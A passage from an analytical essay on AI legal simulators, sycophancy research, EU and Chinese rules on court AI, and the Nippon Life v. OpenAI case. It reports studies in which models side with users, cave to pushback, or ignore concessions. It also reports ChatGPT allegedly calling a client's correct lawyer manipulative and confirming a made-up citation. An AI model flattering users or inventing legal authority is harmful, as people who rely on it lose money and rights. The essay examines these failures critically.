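which means that p must be above 70%. She should take the offer even after the candid adviser supports her claim, at least if money is all she cares about. She may also need a reference from the employer, want a public finding that she was in the right, or be unable to face a year of litigation. A lawyer can ask her about these things. A speech to a judge has no reason to mention them.

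Court data are consistent with this but do not prove it. *The New Pro Se* (2026), a study of civil complaints filed in US federal courts by people without lawyers, compared complaints that showed signs of AI drafting with those that did not. The flagged complaints cited more law. Among complaints not written on standard forms, the flagged ones were also more likely to be dismissed, ended sooner and had no higher win rate. This may be because easier drafting brought weaker cases to court. The study also suggests that chatbots made some people overconfident by agreeing with them.

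### Moot courts and hearing both sides

Lawyers learn about their cases from moot courts, mostly from the questions they are asked. In Zhang and colleagues' simulator, the program generates the questions. The human lawyer makes the argument, finds out which questions are hard to answer and decides what that means for the client. The lawyer also starts with a view of the case, whereas the employee with a transcript may have none.

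The Bayesian example suggests that a simulated advocate can be put to good use arguing the other side's case. If the employee's lawyer asks for the employer's best argument and the program builds it around the employee's email confirming that she had quit, the lawyer has learned something worth telling the client. The program's argument is still not advice, but it helps the lawyer advise the client.

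Another reply is that the client doesn't have to rely on one speech. Two advocates can argue before a neutral judge, as in an adversarial trial, and the client can look at the decision. In *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Jeong and Lee (2026) tested something close to this in criminal cases. Models that predict verdicts usually work from the facts as written judgments describe them, and those descriptions lean toward the prosecution. Jeong and Lee had the same language model play both a judge and a defence lawyer. The lawyer challenged the judge's provisional view on whether there was an offence, whether something such as self-defence justified it, and whether the defendant was personally responsible.

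In Jeong and Lee's first test, adding the lawyer cut the share of innocent defendants whom the model found guilty from 53% to 11%. It also raised the share of guilty defendants whom the model acquitted from 4% to 34%. The average of the two error rates fell from about 29% to 22%, so the lawyer reduced errors overall, but much of the change came from replacing one kind of mistake with another. They describe the lawyer as a counterweight that makes verdicts "fairer rather than sharper".

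The improvement for innocent defendants carried over to real cases. On 3,412 South Korean judgments that ended in acquittal, the version with a defence lawyer wrongly predicted guilt in 17%, compared with 83% for a competing model trained partly on artificial examples of innocence.

A criminal court may welcome that exchange of errors, because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. A client deciding whether to sue has no such reason to prefer one error to the other, since she can lose money by suing on a bad claim or by abandoning a good one. A simulated trial would help her only if its judge reliably identified both good and bad claims and did not favor the better advocate, but the judges in Suttle and Lillis's experiment favored the better advocate.

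Asking the advocates for the odds is unlikely to help. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 policy debates between pairs drawn from ten models. After each speech, the models privately stated their chance of winning. The average rose from 73% to 83% by the last round, although by then each model had received its opponent's earlier speeches. In 62% of the debates, both sides put their chances at 75% or more.

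In a separate set of debates between copies of the same model, Prasad and Nguyen told the debaters that their chance of winning was exactly 50%. Their average estimate still rose to 57%. Human debaters are overconfident too. In an earlier study, college students put their chance of winning at 65% on average. The models tested were from early 2025 and the topics were not legal, so the exact figures may not carry over. Lawyers often guard against overconfidence by asking a colleague outside the case what it is worth.

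### Asking the same model for candid advice

A user can avoid many of these problems by asking for an assessment instead of an advocate. The general-purpose model behind a simulated lawyer can assess the employee's claim as readily as argue it. This is a good objection, and it limits the claim about advice. The step-by-step argument applies to a model instructed to argue a side, and does not show that the same model cannot give advice.

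Removing the role changes the output. In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025) had two models summarize 200 rulings of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court as a judge, as a lawyer for one side or with no role. The summaries written as a defence lawyer or as a lawyer in a private dispute left out more of the relevant facts. Three annotators with Swiss legal training checked a sample of ten cases. In the criminal cases, they judged all the defence summaries by OpenAI's o1 favorable to the defence, but fewer than a fifth of its prosecutor summaries.

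The differences were much smaller on the automated measures. On a bias scale from 0 to 10, the defence and private lawyers' summaries scored only about half a point higher than the judge's. These lawyers were also prompted to present the arguments that supported their client, which partly explains why their summaries were one-sided. The omissions are still dangerous for a client, who can't tell from a summary which facts are missing.

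A model with no assigned side may still take the user's side, which researchers call sycophancy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) defines sycophancy as a tendency to match what the user believes, often making the model's answers less truthful. The paper also cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which a simple statement of opinion led models to agree with wrong beliefs 63.7% of the time on average.

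However, not every change of answer is sycophancy. *BASIL* (2025) points out that a user's statement may contain real evidence, in which case the model should change its answer. For example, an employee who says that her manager threatened her has added a fact as well as a point of view.

*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) describes an experiment that avoids this difficulty. Christian and Mazor wrote 60 disputes over matters such as an overhanging tree, a loan, an inheritance and custody of a child. Each prompt gave both parties' accounts in full and asked which side the model would take. They changed only the labels marking which account was the user's and which was the opponent's, and varied the order of the accounts so that it could not explain the result.

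The labels had a very large effect on both models. For GPT-4.1, making a position the user's own raised that position's score by an average of 9.3 in log-odds, a scale on which equal steps multiply the odds by equal amounts. That is enough to move a model from about 1% support for a position to about 99%. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the average was 16.1. GPT-4.1 still leaned against the user in a minority of the disputes.

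Asking for neutrality did not solve the problem. Qwen strongly favored the user whatever the instruction, and GPT-4.1 overcorrected and favored the other party when told not to be sycophantic. Hiding the user's identity worked better. The researchers showed each model its own answer to a version of the dispute that used labels such as "Person D" and "Person Q". The models usually followed that answer, and were more likely to when it favored the user.

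Both models are now old, and they had to answer in one word. Suttle and Lillis tested newer models on legal disputes. Each judge model first decided a case from the facts and the legal question, then received an argument for the opposite result, with no argument from the other side. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 changed their decisions in 7% to 19% of trials, the two DeepSeek set-ups in about three-quarters, and Qwen3-32B in 81% to 93%.

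The pattern was different when the prompt also contained the model's own first decision, followed by the user's argument against it. GPT-5.1 gave way in 6% to 11% of trials, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 55% to 66%. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy. This setup is a realistic test of advice, because a client who hears that she will probably lose is likely to argue back.

Larger models were generally harder to sway in these one-sided tests, but that may not be true for every kind of pressure. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) reports that false material that looked like legal authority swayed larger models more than smaller ones. A client who pastes in a misleading article about her rights could therefore sway a larger model more than one who merely insists that she is right.

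The closest test of candid advice is *DLawBench*, which has 26 models act as a lawyer meeting a client for the first time. Its 461 cases come from Chinese and US court opinions. The model can question a simulated client for up to ten turns before it writes a memo on the case. The client answers according to what the party believed, while the graders also have the court's findings.

GPT-5.5 scored highest for legal reasoning, at 0.562 out of 1. It scored 0.934 on whether the interview supported the statements in its memo. A memo can therefore be faithful to the client's story and still be wrong about the case. In a dispute over performance pay, Claude Opus 4.6 covered 95% of the relevant facts but resolved none of the legal issues that the experts had listed. It accepted the client's theory that her employer had underpaid her wages without checking whether she had any contractual right to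 the bonus.

Models also did worse with clients who deferred to them or were reluctant to talk than with cooperative clients, but they did nearly as well with clients who challenged them. The employees who most need guidance may therefore get the weakest advice.

These results also show why hiding the user's identity will not be enough. Christian and Mazor's method works on a prompt that contains both sides of the dispute. A client usually has only her own side, and changing "I" to "Person D" leaves her account just as one-sided. To advise the employee well, a model has to ask what her employer would say and whether she wrote anything after she left the building. GPT-5.5 scored 0.576 on the follow-up questions that experts thought a lawyer should ask.

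## Training tools and systems that decide

A law student and the employee who shouted "I resign" can run the same mock trial on the same program and get the same transcript. The student only critiques the arguments in class, but the employee takes a risk when she turns down her employer's $15,000 offer because the simulated judge ruled for her.

### What happens to the output

Training use means that the output only helps someone practise or learn. Decision use means that someone acts on the output in a real case, by filing, settling, suing or ruling, or by deciding not to.

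The danger of using AI in legal decisions depends on whether anyone can correct a mistake before it binds a person, and whether someone independent judges the output. When a lawyer files a machine-written brief, the opponent can challenge it and the judge can reject it.

A settlement usually has neither protection. Once the employee signs, she generally cannot reopen the deal on the grounds that a program misjudged her chances. A mistaken decision not to sue may be the hardest to catch, since no opponent or judge sees the reasoning, and the decision becomes final when the deadline for suing passes.

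The same program can be used both for training and for making decisions. The employee's lawyer might practise her opening speech against a simulated opponent, then use the simulated verdict to decide what settlement to demand. A "for training only" label would accurately describe only the first use.

An outsider may not be able to tell whether a session is training or decision use, because the difference depends on the person's reasons. Someone may start a session for practice and come away persuaded. Whether the facts are real is a practical clue, because nobody can settle an invented case, while a session on a real one can turn into decision use without anyone intending it.

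Training can also do harm, because a lawyer who learns a wrong rule in an exercise may apply it to a client's case a year later. By then she will have had chances to learn of the mistake from teachers, colleagues and her own research. A tool can therefore be good enough for training but not for making decisions, though it still has to teach the right things.

### Simulated justices

Lawyers with money can rehearse an appeal before former judges, while others practise alone with questions on index cards. Zhang and colleagues built their simulator to narrow that gap and tested it on 62 cases the US Supreme Court heard in the first half of 2024. The program receives the facts, the legal question, the argument so far and the name of the justice who speaks next, and writes that justice's remark. Some versions work from instructions alone, and others can also search the case file and look up how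 the justice has voted.

Zhang and colleagues then planted bad behavior in the advocate's last answer to see whether the simulated justice would react. They also compared the simulated questions with the issues raised in the real hearings.

| What a simulated justice should do | How often it happened |
|---|---|
| Challenge a breach of courtroom decorum | Less than 40% of the time, even for the best simulators |
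| Challenge political provocation | Less than 10% |
| Challenge an advocate who concedes the whole case | Less than 10% |
| Raise some part of each real issue | More than 60% of issues for five of eight simulators |
| Raise every part of each real issue | 41% of issues for the best simulator |
| Catch a planted flaw in the argument | More than 80% for the best models on seven of ten types of flaw |

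A simulated justice that carries on as normal after the advocate has conceded the case provides poor practice. Zhang and colleagues suggest sycophancy as a cause. Yet the simulated questions were more combative overall than the real ones, partly because real hearings often begin with neutral questions about the background. A trainee could easily mistake this combative tone for a thorough test of her argument.

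The results on flawed arguments are more encouraging. The simulators caught most kinds of flaw, though they were weak on misuse of numbers and unrepresentative samples. They did better when prompted to pick at small logical errors, so a teacher can improve the exercise just by rewriting the prompt.

The figures on legal issues probably overstate how well the simulators perform. The researchers generated questions from all nine justices three times for each opening statement, so a lawyer who runs the program once would probably face fewer of the issues. They used a language model, gpt-oss-120b, to judge which issues the questions covered, and the simulators built on that model scored highest on full coverage. The simulators also produced a narrower range of questions than real justices ask.

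People who compared individual remarks often preferred the simulated ones. The real justices' remarks had a win rate of 41%, counting ties as half, while four of the eight simulators scored between 49% and 56%. These scores don't make the software a better judge, because real justices sometimes use a turn for procedure or a neutral comment, while the models were instructed to probe the argument every time. None of the raters had argued before an appellate court.

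The models in the study, which include GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now old, and newer ones may detect a concession more reliably. A better model would still leave the main gap in the evidence, because Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether people argued better after practising with the simulator.

### Simulated witnesses

A deposition teaches the different skill of getting a clear answer from a person who may be frightened, hostile or unable to stop talking. WitnessSim represents a witness with six numbers between 0 and 1, for composure, knowledge, agreeableness, verbosity, rigidity and performance. Each of its ten types of witness has its own starting values. The inventive and talkative witnesses are similar except in knowledge, which starts at 0.20 for the inventive witness and 0.70 for the talkative one.

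Every question changes the numbers. The program first scores the pressure in the wording:

p = 0.1 + 0.2h + 0.1m

Here h is the number of high-pressure words or phrases and m the number of medium-pressure ones, and the program keeps p between 0 and 1. It then works out the stress on the witness:

stress = 0.5p + 0.3s + 0.2L

The sensitivity of the topic is s, and L is 1 for a leading question, which suggests its own answer, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the employee's lawyer, practising on a simulated manager, asks a leading question with one high-pressure and one medium-pressure phrase, on a topic with a sensitivity of 0.5. Pressure is 0.4, so stress is 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.55. If she asked the question in an open form with the same pressure phrases, stress would be 0.35.

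Stress lowers the manager's composure, and pressure makes him less cooperative and more rigid. When the pressure stops, the numbers gradually return toward their starting values. The program gives a language model these numbers, the witness's background and the conversation, and the model writes the answer. An instructor can inspect why a witness became difficult, which is harder with a chatbot that is only told to be hostile. But the program uses a list of phrases to determine pressure, so a trainee might learn to use those phrases instead of asking a good question.

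Vetticaden and colleagues tested WitnessSim with 300 deposition and trial transcripts from opioid litigation. Three lawyers also compared short passages of simulated and real testimony, without knowing which was which, and chose the more plausible.

| Lawyer | Chose simulated | Chose real | Tie | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Associate | 15 | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| Senior litigator | 16 | 14 | 11 | 8 |
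| Senior arbitration counsel | 0 | 45 | 5 | 0 |

The arbitration counsel had an engineering background and had worked on deposition simulators, and so probably knew what machine-written text looks like. The simulation was therefore good enough for two practising lawyers but still had recognizable faults. Over longer sessions, the simulated witnesses' emotions also varied less than real witnesses' emotions.

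The witnesses did respond to questioning technique. Their answers averaged 176 words for open questions, 87 for closed questions and 68 for high-pressure ones. In 93% of the tests with an evasive witness, the witness dodged at first, then gave way when asked more specific questions. Lawyers' techniques got a usable answer from a combative witness in 98% of tests, though nearly all of those answers still sounded hostile.

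Vetticaden and colleagues treat these rates as evidence that the simulator is useful for teaching, but the rates may also be a problem. A trainee who finds that the right technique nearly always works may expect the same with a real witness, who can keep saying that he doesn't remember. The paper warns that an unrealistically compliant witness may teach the wrong lessons, and it does not test whether lawyers improve.

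Law firms are already using simulations without waiting for that test. Runyon's *How AI simulation could reshape legal training and education* describes DepoSim, a product from the training company AltaClaro. The simulated witness has a fixed set of true facts but considerable freedom in how it answers, and users can adjust how hostile the witness and the opposing lawyer are. The head of one litigation department demonstrated it live to 500 attorneys. Mentors use its feedback to coach junior lawyers. Associates also use it to prepare for real depositions, which is very close to using a training product to make decisions in real cases.

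### Coaches that law professors build

Teachers can now build a simulator without a software team. *Trial by AI* (Serra, 2026) describes tools that professors at the University of Missouri-Kansas City made from customized versions of ChatGPT, without any background in coding. A professor uploads course materials and writes instructions in ordinary English. The program can then play a witness, object as opposing counsel, rule on the objection as judge and comment on the student's performance. One tool, MootMentorAI, is for the first-year moot court exercise, and another covers family law hearings.

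In sample instructions for a robbery case, Serra tells the program to encourage students to adjust their strategy "without providing direct legal advice". That limit is easy to keep when the robbery is fictional, because nobody's liberty depends on the answer. It is harder to keep in a law school clinic, where a student could enter a real client's facts and ask the same program which argument to use.

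The professor is an important safeguard in this design because she can test the program, read transcripts that students share and correct mistakes, but she can also introduce mistakes. In Serra's example of how to correct a vague answer about robbery, the text labelled as correct describes one of Missouri's two levels of robbery as a felony and the other as a misdemeanor. Both are felonies under Missouri's criminal code. A tool that followed this example would repeat the error to every student, with the professor's apparent approval.

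The evidence that the coaches work is mostly comments from early users. One student said the tool reduced anxiety, and a research assistant thought students should use it at least five times. Serra cites gains of 15% to 20% from AI supplements in other kinds of teaching, but acknowledges that nobody had studied this in trial advocacy.

Researchers could run a fair and fairly simple test by giving one group of students several weeks with a simulator and another group the same hours of ordinary practice, then having experienced lawyers grade both groups on a new case before a human judge. Until someone does this, the case for using simulators in training rests on the realistic exercises they provide and the limited harm if they fail. A student who gains nothing from the tool has lost some hours of practice, which is less serious than losing a settlement, as the employee who relies on it could.

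### How EU law classifies the tools

A regulator cannot watch what every user does with a transcript, so the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, starts with the use intended by the provider, usually the company that makes the system. Apart from its bans, the Act's strictest rules apply to systems it classifies as high-risk. These are either part of regulated products or have uses listed in the Act's Annex III. The Act exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research, and this exemption would cover most of the court simulators in research papers.

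The Act defines a system's intended purpose as "the use for which that system is intended by the provider". Instructions, advertising, sales materials and technical documents count as evidence of that purpose. In draft guidelines, the Commission says that a system is high-risk if the company's examples or product positioning promote a high-risk use, even if the terms of service disclaim that use. A company that sells judges a program for drafting verdicts therefore could not escape the high-risk rules by calling it a training aid.

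Point 8 of Annex III covers systems for use by a judicial authority, or on its behalf, to help research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to particular facts. It also covers similar tools for arbitration and other out-of-court procedures if the result has legal effects for the parties. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give many examples.

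| Tool | Classification in the draft |
|---|---|
| Drafts a judgment or its reasoning for a judge | High-risk |
| Picks precedents to fit the facts and suggests to a judge how they apply | High-risk |
| Extracts and groups the facts of similar claims, and does nothing else | Can be exempt as a preparatory task |
| Sorts incoming claims by type of case | Exempt as a narrow or preparatory task |
| Improves the style of a judgment that a judge has written | Exempt because it improves finished human work |
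| Tells visitors to a court's website about deadlines and forms | Outside point 8 |
| Helps a lawyer prepare documents for a court | Outside point 8 |

The Act exempts four kinds of work: performing narrow procedural tasks, improving finished human work, detecting patterns in past decisions, and preparing for an assessment. None of these exemptions applies if the system profiles people. A program that groups similar claims may qualify as preparation, but if it also finds the reasoning in earlier cases and suggests text for the new decision, the Commission treats the whole system as high-risk.

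Court simulations divide a trial among several agents. The Commission would assess these agents together if their combined output materially influences a judge's decision, even if a developer argued that the simulated clerk only organizes the file and the simulated lawyers only list arguments.

These guidelines are still a draft and will not be binding even when final. The European Commission published them for comment in May 2026. According to the compliance company Secure Privacy, the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act.

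Point 8 is meant to protect judicial decisions from bias, error and opacity. Excluding lawyers' own tools fits that purpose because the opposing side and the judge can still test what a lawyer files. But point 8 also excludes tools that the parties use themselves. A program that recommends that the employee reject a settlement falls outside it, even though no judge will check that advice.

A law school's trial coach, by contrast, might be high-risk, because Annex III separately covers systems that educational institutions use to evaluate learning outcomes. If the coach's scores count toward a student's grade, it helps make a real decision about the student, even though the case is simulated. The Act could therefore place stricter duties on a tool that grades a student's cross-examination than on one that helps a client decide whether to sue.

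### Human oversight, and a change of purpose

The AgentCourt statement treats review by a lawyer as the step that makes output fit for practical use. Under the European Commission's reading of EU law, however, adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk category. The reviewer's role can only help show that the system does a minor task, such as preparing a file. A system that drafts judgments is high-risk however carefully a judge reads the drafts.

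Human oversight is mandatory for systems in that category. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. This is more demanding than a sentence telling users to consult a professional, because the provider must give reviewers a real chance to disagree, though they may not take it.

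Article 25 covers tools whose intended purpose changes. Suppose a company sells a mock-trial program to law schools, and a court administration adapts it to draft small-claims judgments. That change can make the system high-risk, in which case the court administration takes on the provider's legal duties and the original company is no longer the provider of that version.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) requires the original company in this situation to cooperate with the new provider, supply technical documents, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give access for testing. The company has none of these duties if it clearly specified that its product was not to be turned into a high-risk system. A well-written training-only warning therefore has a slightly perverse legal effect. It protects the original company, but a court that ignores the warning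 may have to work without the company's knowledge of how the system fails.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but the 2026 regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including point 8. A system already on the market by then will come under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. But providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities, which presumably include courts, must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

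Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, reports that one harmonized standard, on quality management, appeared that month and the others were still in development. So a European court that buys a drafting tool today chooses it before most of the standards exist.

### Assisting judges in China

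In December 2022, China's highest court, the Supreme People's Court, issued an opinion on the use of AI in the courts. The opinion states that AI may only assist judges and may not decide cases in their place, however advanced the technology becomes. Judges can use its results for reference, but they make the decision and bear responsibility for it. Users can also decline an AI system's help or stop using it at any time.

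The Chinese opinion encourages courts to use AI to find similar cases, recommend legal provisions and help draft documents. In the EU, a tool that did these things by analysing the facts of a case for a judge would probably be high-risk, and its provider would have to meet the Act's requirements. The opinion puts more weight on the judge's responsibility, while the EU puts more on how the provider builds and tests the product.

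Both approaches leave the final ruling to a person, but a judge who adopts a recommended sentence, or moves partway toward it, has still used the software to decide. The Chinese opinion also supports software that flags judgments departing from those in similar cases. Such a warning could catch a mistake, but it could also put pressure on a judge who had a good reason to treat the case differently.

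### A deposition tomorrow

Suppose the employee's lawyer will question the manager under oath tomorrow, and tonight she practises on a simulated version of him. So far this is training use, even though the case is real, because she is using the program to improve her own questions and only the real manager's answers will count. If she finds that her questions are too long or let him avoid the point, she can fix them without risk to her client.

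It becomes decision use when she treats the simulated answers as a prediction. Perhaps the simulated manager has a convincing explanation for why he took the shouted words as a resignation, so she drops the subject from the real deposition to save time. The real manager might have had no explanation. She may not get another chance to ask him, because a deposition in US federal court normally lasts no more than one day of seven hours, and a lawyer generally needs the other side's agreement or the court's permission to question the same witness again.

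The opposite error, adding a useless question because of the simulation, is easier to repair. The lawyer loses a few minutes and learns from the manager's answer that the question was useless. A sensible rule for the night before is to let the program add questions to the list but not remove any. If she wants to drop one, her reason should come from the documents or her strategy, not from the simulation.

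### A mock trial to price a settlement

Suppose the employee has no lawyer and wants to know whether to accept the $15,000. As in the earlier example, winning would bring her $50,000 and suing would cost $20,000, so suing is worth more on average than accepting only if her chance of winning is above 70%. She runs 20 mock trials on her claim and wins 15, or 75%, which looks like a reason to sue.

This counts as using the program to make a decision, even if its makers call it an educational game. She acts on the output herself, nobody independent assesses it, and the offer may be gone by the time she discovers a mistake.

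The number is also much weaker than it looks. With 20 trials, the usual margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 20) ≈ 0.19

so the result is compatible with a rate anywhere from about 56% to 94%. She could run 2,000 trials and win 1,500, which would reduce the margin to about two percentage points. But she would then have a precise estimate of how often the simulated judge rules for the simulated employee. More trials cannot reveal an email she left out, or show how her employer's real lawyer would argue.

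If her actual chance of winning is 50%, suing is worth $50,000 × 0.5 − $20,000 = $5,000 on average. Rejecting the offer would then cost her an expected $10,000, and the thousands of extra trials would have made her more confident in rejecting it.

Lawyers also run mock trials before settlement talks, so the practice itself is not foolish. They can compare the result with similar cases, their knowledge of the local court and the evidence the other side has disclosed. The employee, like a lawyer, can learn more from the other side's best arguments than from the score. If those arguments affect her choice, that is still decision use, but she can check a fact such as the evening email herself, unlike a 75% chance of winning.

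### A clerk and a simulated judgment

A law clerk is a lawyer who helps a judge with research and drafting. Suppose the clerk in the employee's case enters both sides' filings into a court simulator, reads its judgment and then writes a memo for the judge. This is decision use if the simulated judgment affects what the memo recommends, even if the clerk copies nothing and considers the simulation background reading.

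This case is serious because the judge is supposed to be the independent check on everyone else. If the clerk relies on a bad simulation, the two sides may never find out. The lawyers cannot challenge an argument that appeared only in the simulation, and an appeal court will see the judge's reasons but not the text that influenced them. The judge can still disagree with the memo, but may not know that part of it came from a machine.

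In Europe, a simulator sold to courts for this purpose would fall within point 8. The answer is less clear if the clerk uses a program intended only for students. The maker's purpose has not changed, and it is uncertain whether one clerk's private use would modify that purpose under Article 25. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on that article. Under the Chinese opinion, the judge would remain responsible for the ruling. That rule is clear, but it gives the parties no way to find out about the simulation.

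The clerk could use AI more safely after the judge has written a draft. The Commission's guidelines would exempt a tool that compares a draft judgment with the case file and lists factual questions the draft doesn't address, as long as the tool doesn't suggest the answers. In the employee's case, the tool might flag that the draft never mentions her email. The judge would then have to read the email and decide what it meant.

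## Who may give legal advice under licensing law

The EU's high-risk rules leave out programs that advise the parties to a dispute. In the United States, such programs raise questions under much older state laws that reserve legal work for licensed lawyers. Suppose the employee who shouted "I resign" asks a friend about the $15,000 offer, and the friend studies her papers and tells her to sue. In many states, the friend may well have engaged in the unauthorized practice of law, even if the advice was good. US courts have only begun to consider whether a company also does so when its chatbot gives her the same advice.

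### What a licence secures

A licensed lawyer has passed an examination and a character check. He must keep his client's secrets and must not advise her employer on the same dispute. If he breaks those rules, the authorities can suspend him or take away his licence, and if his careless advice costs her money, she can sue him. She may have trouble collecting, though, because most states don't require lawyers to carry malpractice insurance.

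The examination is no longer much of an obstacle for software. Nippon Life (2026), an insurer that is suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's legal work, acknowledges in its complaint that ChatGPT scored 297 on the Uniform Bar Examination, which is above the pass mark in every state that uses the test. A high score doesn't provide the other protections of licensing. A chatbot may be advising the employer at the same time as the employee, and it has no licence that could be revoked. Its maker could provide some of these protections, for example by promising confidentiality and accepting liability for bad advice, but consumer terms of service tend to do the reverse.

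Under licensing law, the AgentCourt disclaimer that its output is not formal legal advice could help an enforcer. A simulated advocate has no licence, so it cannot give formal legal advice, but the statutes target advice from people without licences. A developer who uses the disclaimer admits that no licensed person is responsible for the output, which is part of what an enforcer would have to prove. To avoid these laws, the developer needs the stronger claim that the output is not legal advice at all.

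### People, companies and software

Some states once placed few limits on who could practise law. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) cites an 1842 New Hampshire law that gave the right to every citizen over 21, and Indiana's 1851 constitution, which gave it to every voter. Illinois was stricter. In *Robb v. Smith* (1841), its Supreme Court refused a brief that a plaintiff's unlicensed agent had signed. The court said the rule protected the client from "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders".

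That reasoning explains why people may represent themselves. The rule protects clients from bad representatives, and someone who argues her own case has no client to harm. She bears the consequences and answers directly to the judge. Federal law expressly lets people conduct their own cases in federal court. This exemption covers only the litigant, not a friend who drafts her papers. Since the 1930s, Illinois courts have defined legal practice to include preparing court papers and, in general, "all advice to clients" on legal matters.

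Companies face a further barrier because only a human being can qualify as a lawyer. By the late 1800s, corporations were competing with attorneys for legal work, and in 1917 Illinois banned them from providing legal services to customers. Most states also bar non-lawyers from owning law firms. Georgetown Law's *Musk's Grok AI Faces Risks Over Unlicensed Medical and Legal Claims* compares that restriction to Texas's ban on corporations practising medicine, which is meant to keep business interests from influencing a doctor's judgment. The same concern about business interests applies to a chatbot whose maker earns more when people keep using it.

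Software is harder to classify because it can resemble a book or a friend giving advice. New York's highest court decided in 1967 that a do-it-yourself guide to avoiding probate was not legal practice because its author did not advise any particular reader. After a federal judge banned Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that produced wills and contracts from a user's answers, the Texas legislature quickly changed the law in 1999 to exempt software that clearly tells users it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice. In 2021, Germany's Federal Court of Justice similarly allowed a program that assembled contracts from fixed questions and stock clauses, because the court did not regard this as handling an individual's legal case.

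Those programs were essentially elaborate forms. A chatbot that asks the employee whether she wrote anything after she left, reads her email and recommends the settlement is doing what the friend did. The Texas exemption might still cover the chatbot if the warning is clear enough, which would give a disclaimer legal force there. But the legislature wrote that exemption decades before software could discuss someone's case with them.

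In England and Wales, anyone may give ordinary legal advice. The law reserves only certain activities for authorized people, including conducting litigation and speaking for someone in court. A chatbot could lawfully tell the employee to sue, but its maker would need authorization to run the case for her. Whether a speech counts as advice therefore matters much less for licensing there than in Chicago.

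### The Dela Torre dispute

Nippon Life's case against OpenAI arose in Chicago from an insurance dispute that had apparently ended. Graciela Dela Torre had disability insurance with Nippon through her employer. The insurer approved her claim for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow in August 2019, but stopped paying in November 2021 because it had decided that she no longer met the policy's definition of disabled. She sued, and in January 2024 she settled, giving up all claims connected with the policy in return for a payment. The court dismissed the case "with prejudice", which means she could not bring it again.

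A year later, according to Nippon's complaint, Dela Torre wrote to her lawyer that the settlement rested on errors and missing documents and that she wanted to reopen the case. He disagreed about the errors and reminded her that she had signed a release. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, meaning manipulating her into doubting her own judgment. ChatGPT replied that he was, because he had dismissed her perspective and deflected responsibility. She fired her lawyers, returned to court on her own, and used ChatGPT to draft her papers.

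Her lawyer had given her the candid advice that Rule 2.1 requires, and he was right. About three weeks after she asked, the judge refused to reopen the case, writing that "her second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit". If Nippon's account is accurate, ChatGPT answered a question about the tone of the letter and left her worse informed about the law, a real-world example of the sycophancy that researchers have measured in experiments.

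The motion also had a basic legal problem. It relied partly on a federal rule that lets a court undo a judgment because of fraud or misconduct by an opposing party, but Dela Torre was accusing her own lawyer, who she said had pressured her into signing a blank signature page. A reviewer who checked only whether the rule existed would have missed this problem.

The filings continued after the judge's refusal. Dela Torre had already started a second lawsuit against two other companies, and in March 2025 she added Nippon to it. Kalish counts more than 60 filings across the two cases. The lists in Nippon's complaint total 87, excluding the motion to reopen and one request that appears on two lists. The filings include a subpoena in the closed case that gave Nippon five days to hand over surveillance records and legal communications, and a demand for medical proof that Nippon's lawyer was injured,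 after the court had already given him more time.

One filing cited *Carr v. Gateway*, supposedly a 2013 federal decision from South Carolina about arbitration. The cited volume and pages contain cases about overtime pay and workplace discrimination. For Nippon's complaint, someone asked ChatGPT about the case, and it confirmed the citation and produced a summary. In 2011, the Illinois Supreme Court decided a *Carr v. Gateway* about an arbitration clause, so the model may have attached an invented citation to a real name.

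Nippon says the filings cost it about $300,000. In March 2026 it sued OpenAI for that sum plus $10 million in punitive damages, and asked the court to stop OpenAI from practising law in Illinois. These are one side's allegations. Nippon's evidence that ChatGPT wrote all the filings is mostly their style, including the same scales-of-justice icons that appear in ChatGPT's answers, although Dela Torre has described ChatGPT as a tool for people without lawyers.

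By Nippon's account, Dela Torre had lawyers and dismissed them after ChatGPT contradicted the correct answer one of them had given her. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* describes her as an unrepresented person who turned to the only legal resource she could access, which is true of many people who use chatbots but fits her poorly.

### Whether software can intend anything

Nippon makes three claims, which need different kinds of proof.

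| Claim | What Nippon must show | Whether intention matters |
|---|---|---|
| Interference with a contract | OpenAI knew of the settlement and intentionally, without justification, induced Dela Torre to break it | Yes |
| Abuse of process | Dela Torre misused court procedure for an improper purpose, and OpenAI knowingly helped | Yes |
| Unlicensed practice of law | OpenAI practised law in Illinois without a licence | Not in the wording Nippon quotes |

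In May 2026, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case. The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026) quotes the company's argument that ChatGPT "is not a person" and has no legal knowledge or skill. OpenAI also argues that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself using a tool, and that the judge in her cases was the right person to deal with bad arguments. It calls ChatGPT a helpful research aid that advances access to justice.

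Kalish accuses OpenAI of contradicting itself by praising ChatGPT's legal usefulness while describing it as a machine that predicts words. The two positions are not strictly inconsistent, since a law book also helps people without having knowledge or skill. But unlike a book, ChatGPT can read a particular lawyer's letter and tell the client that her lawyer is manipulating her.

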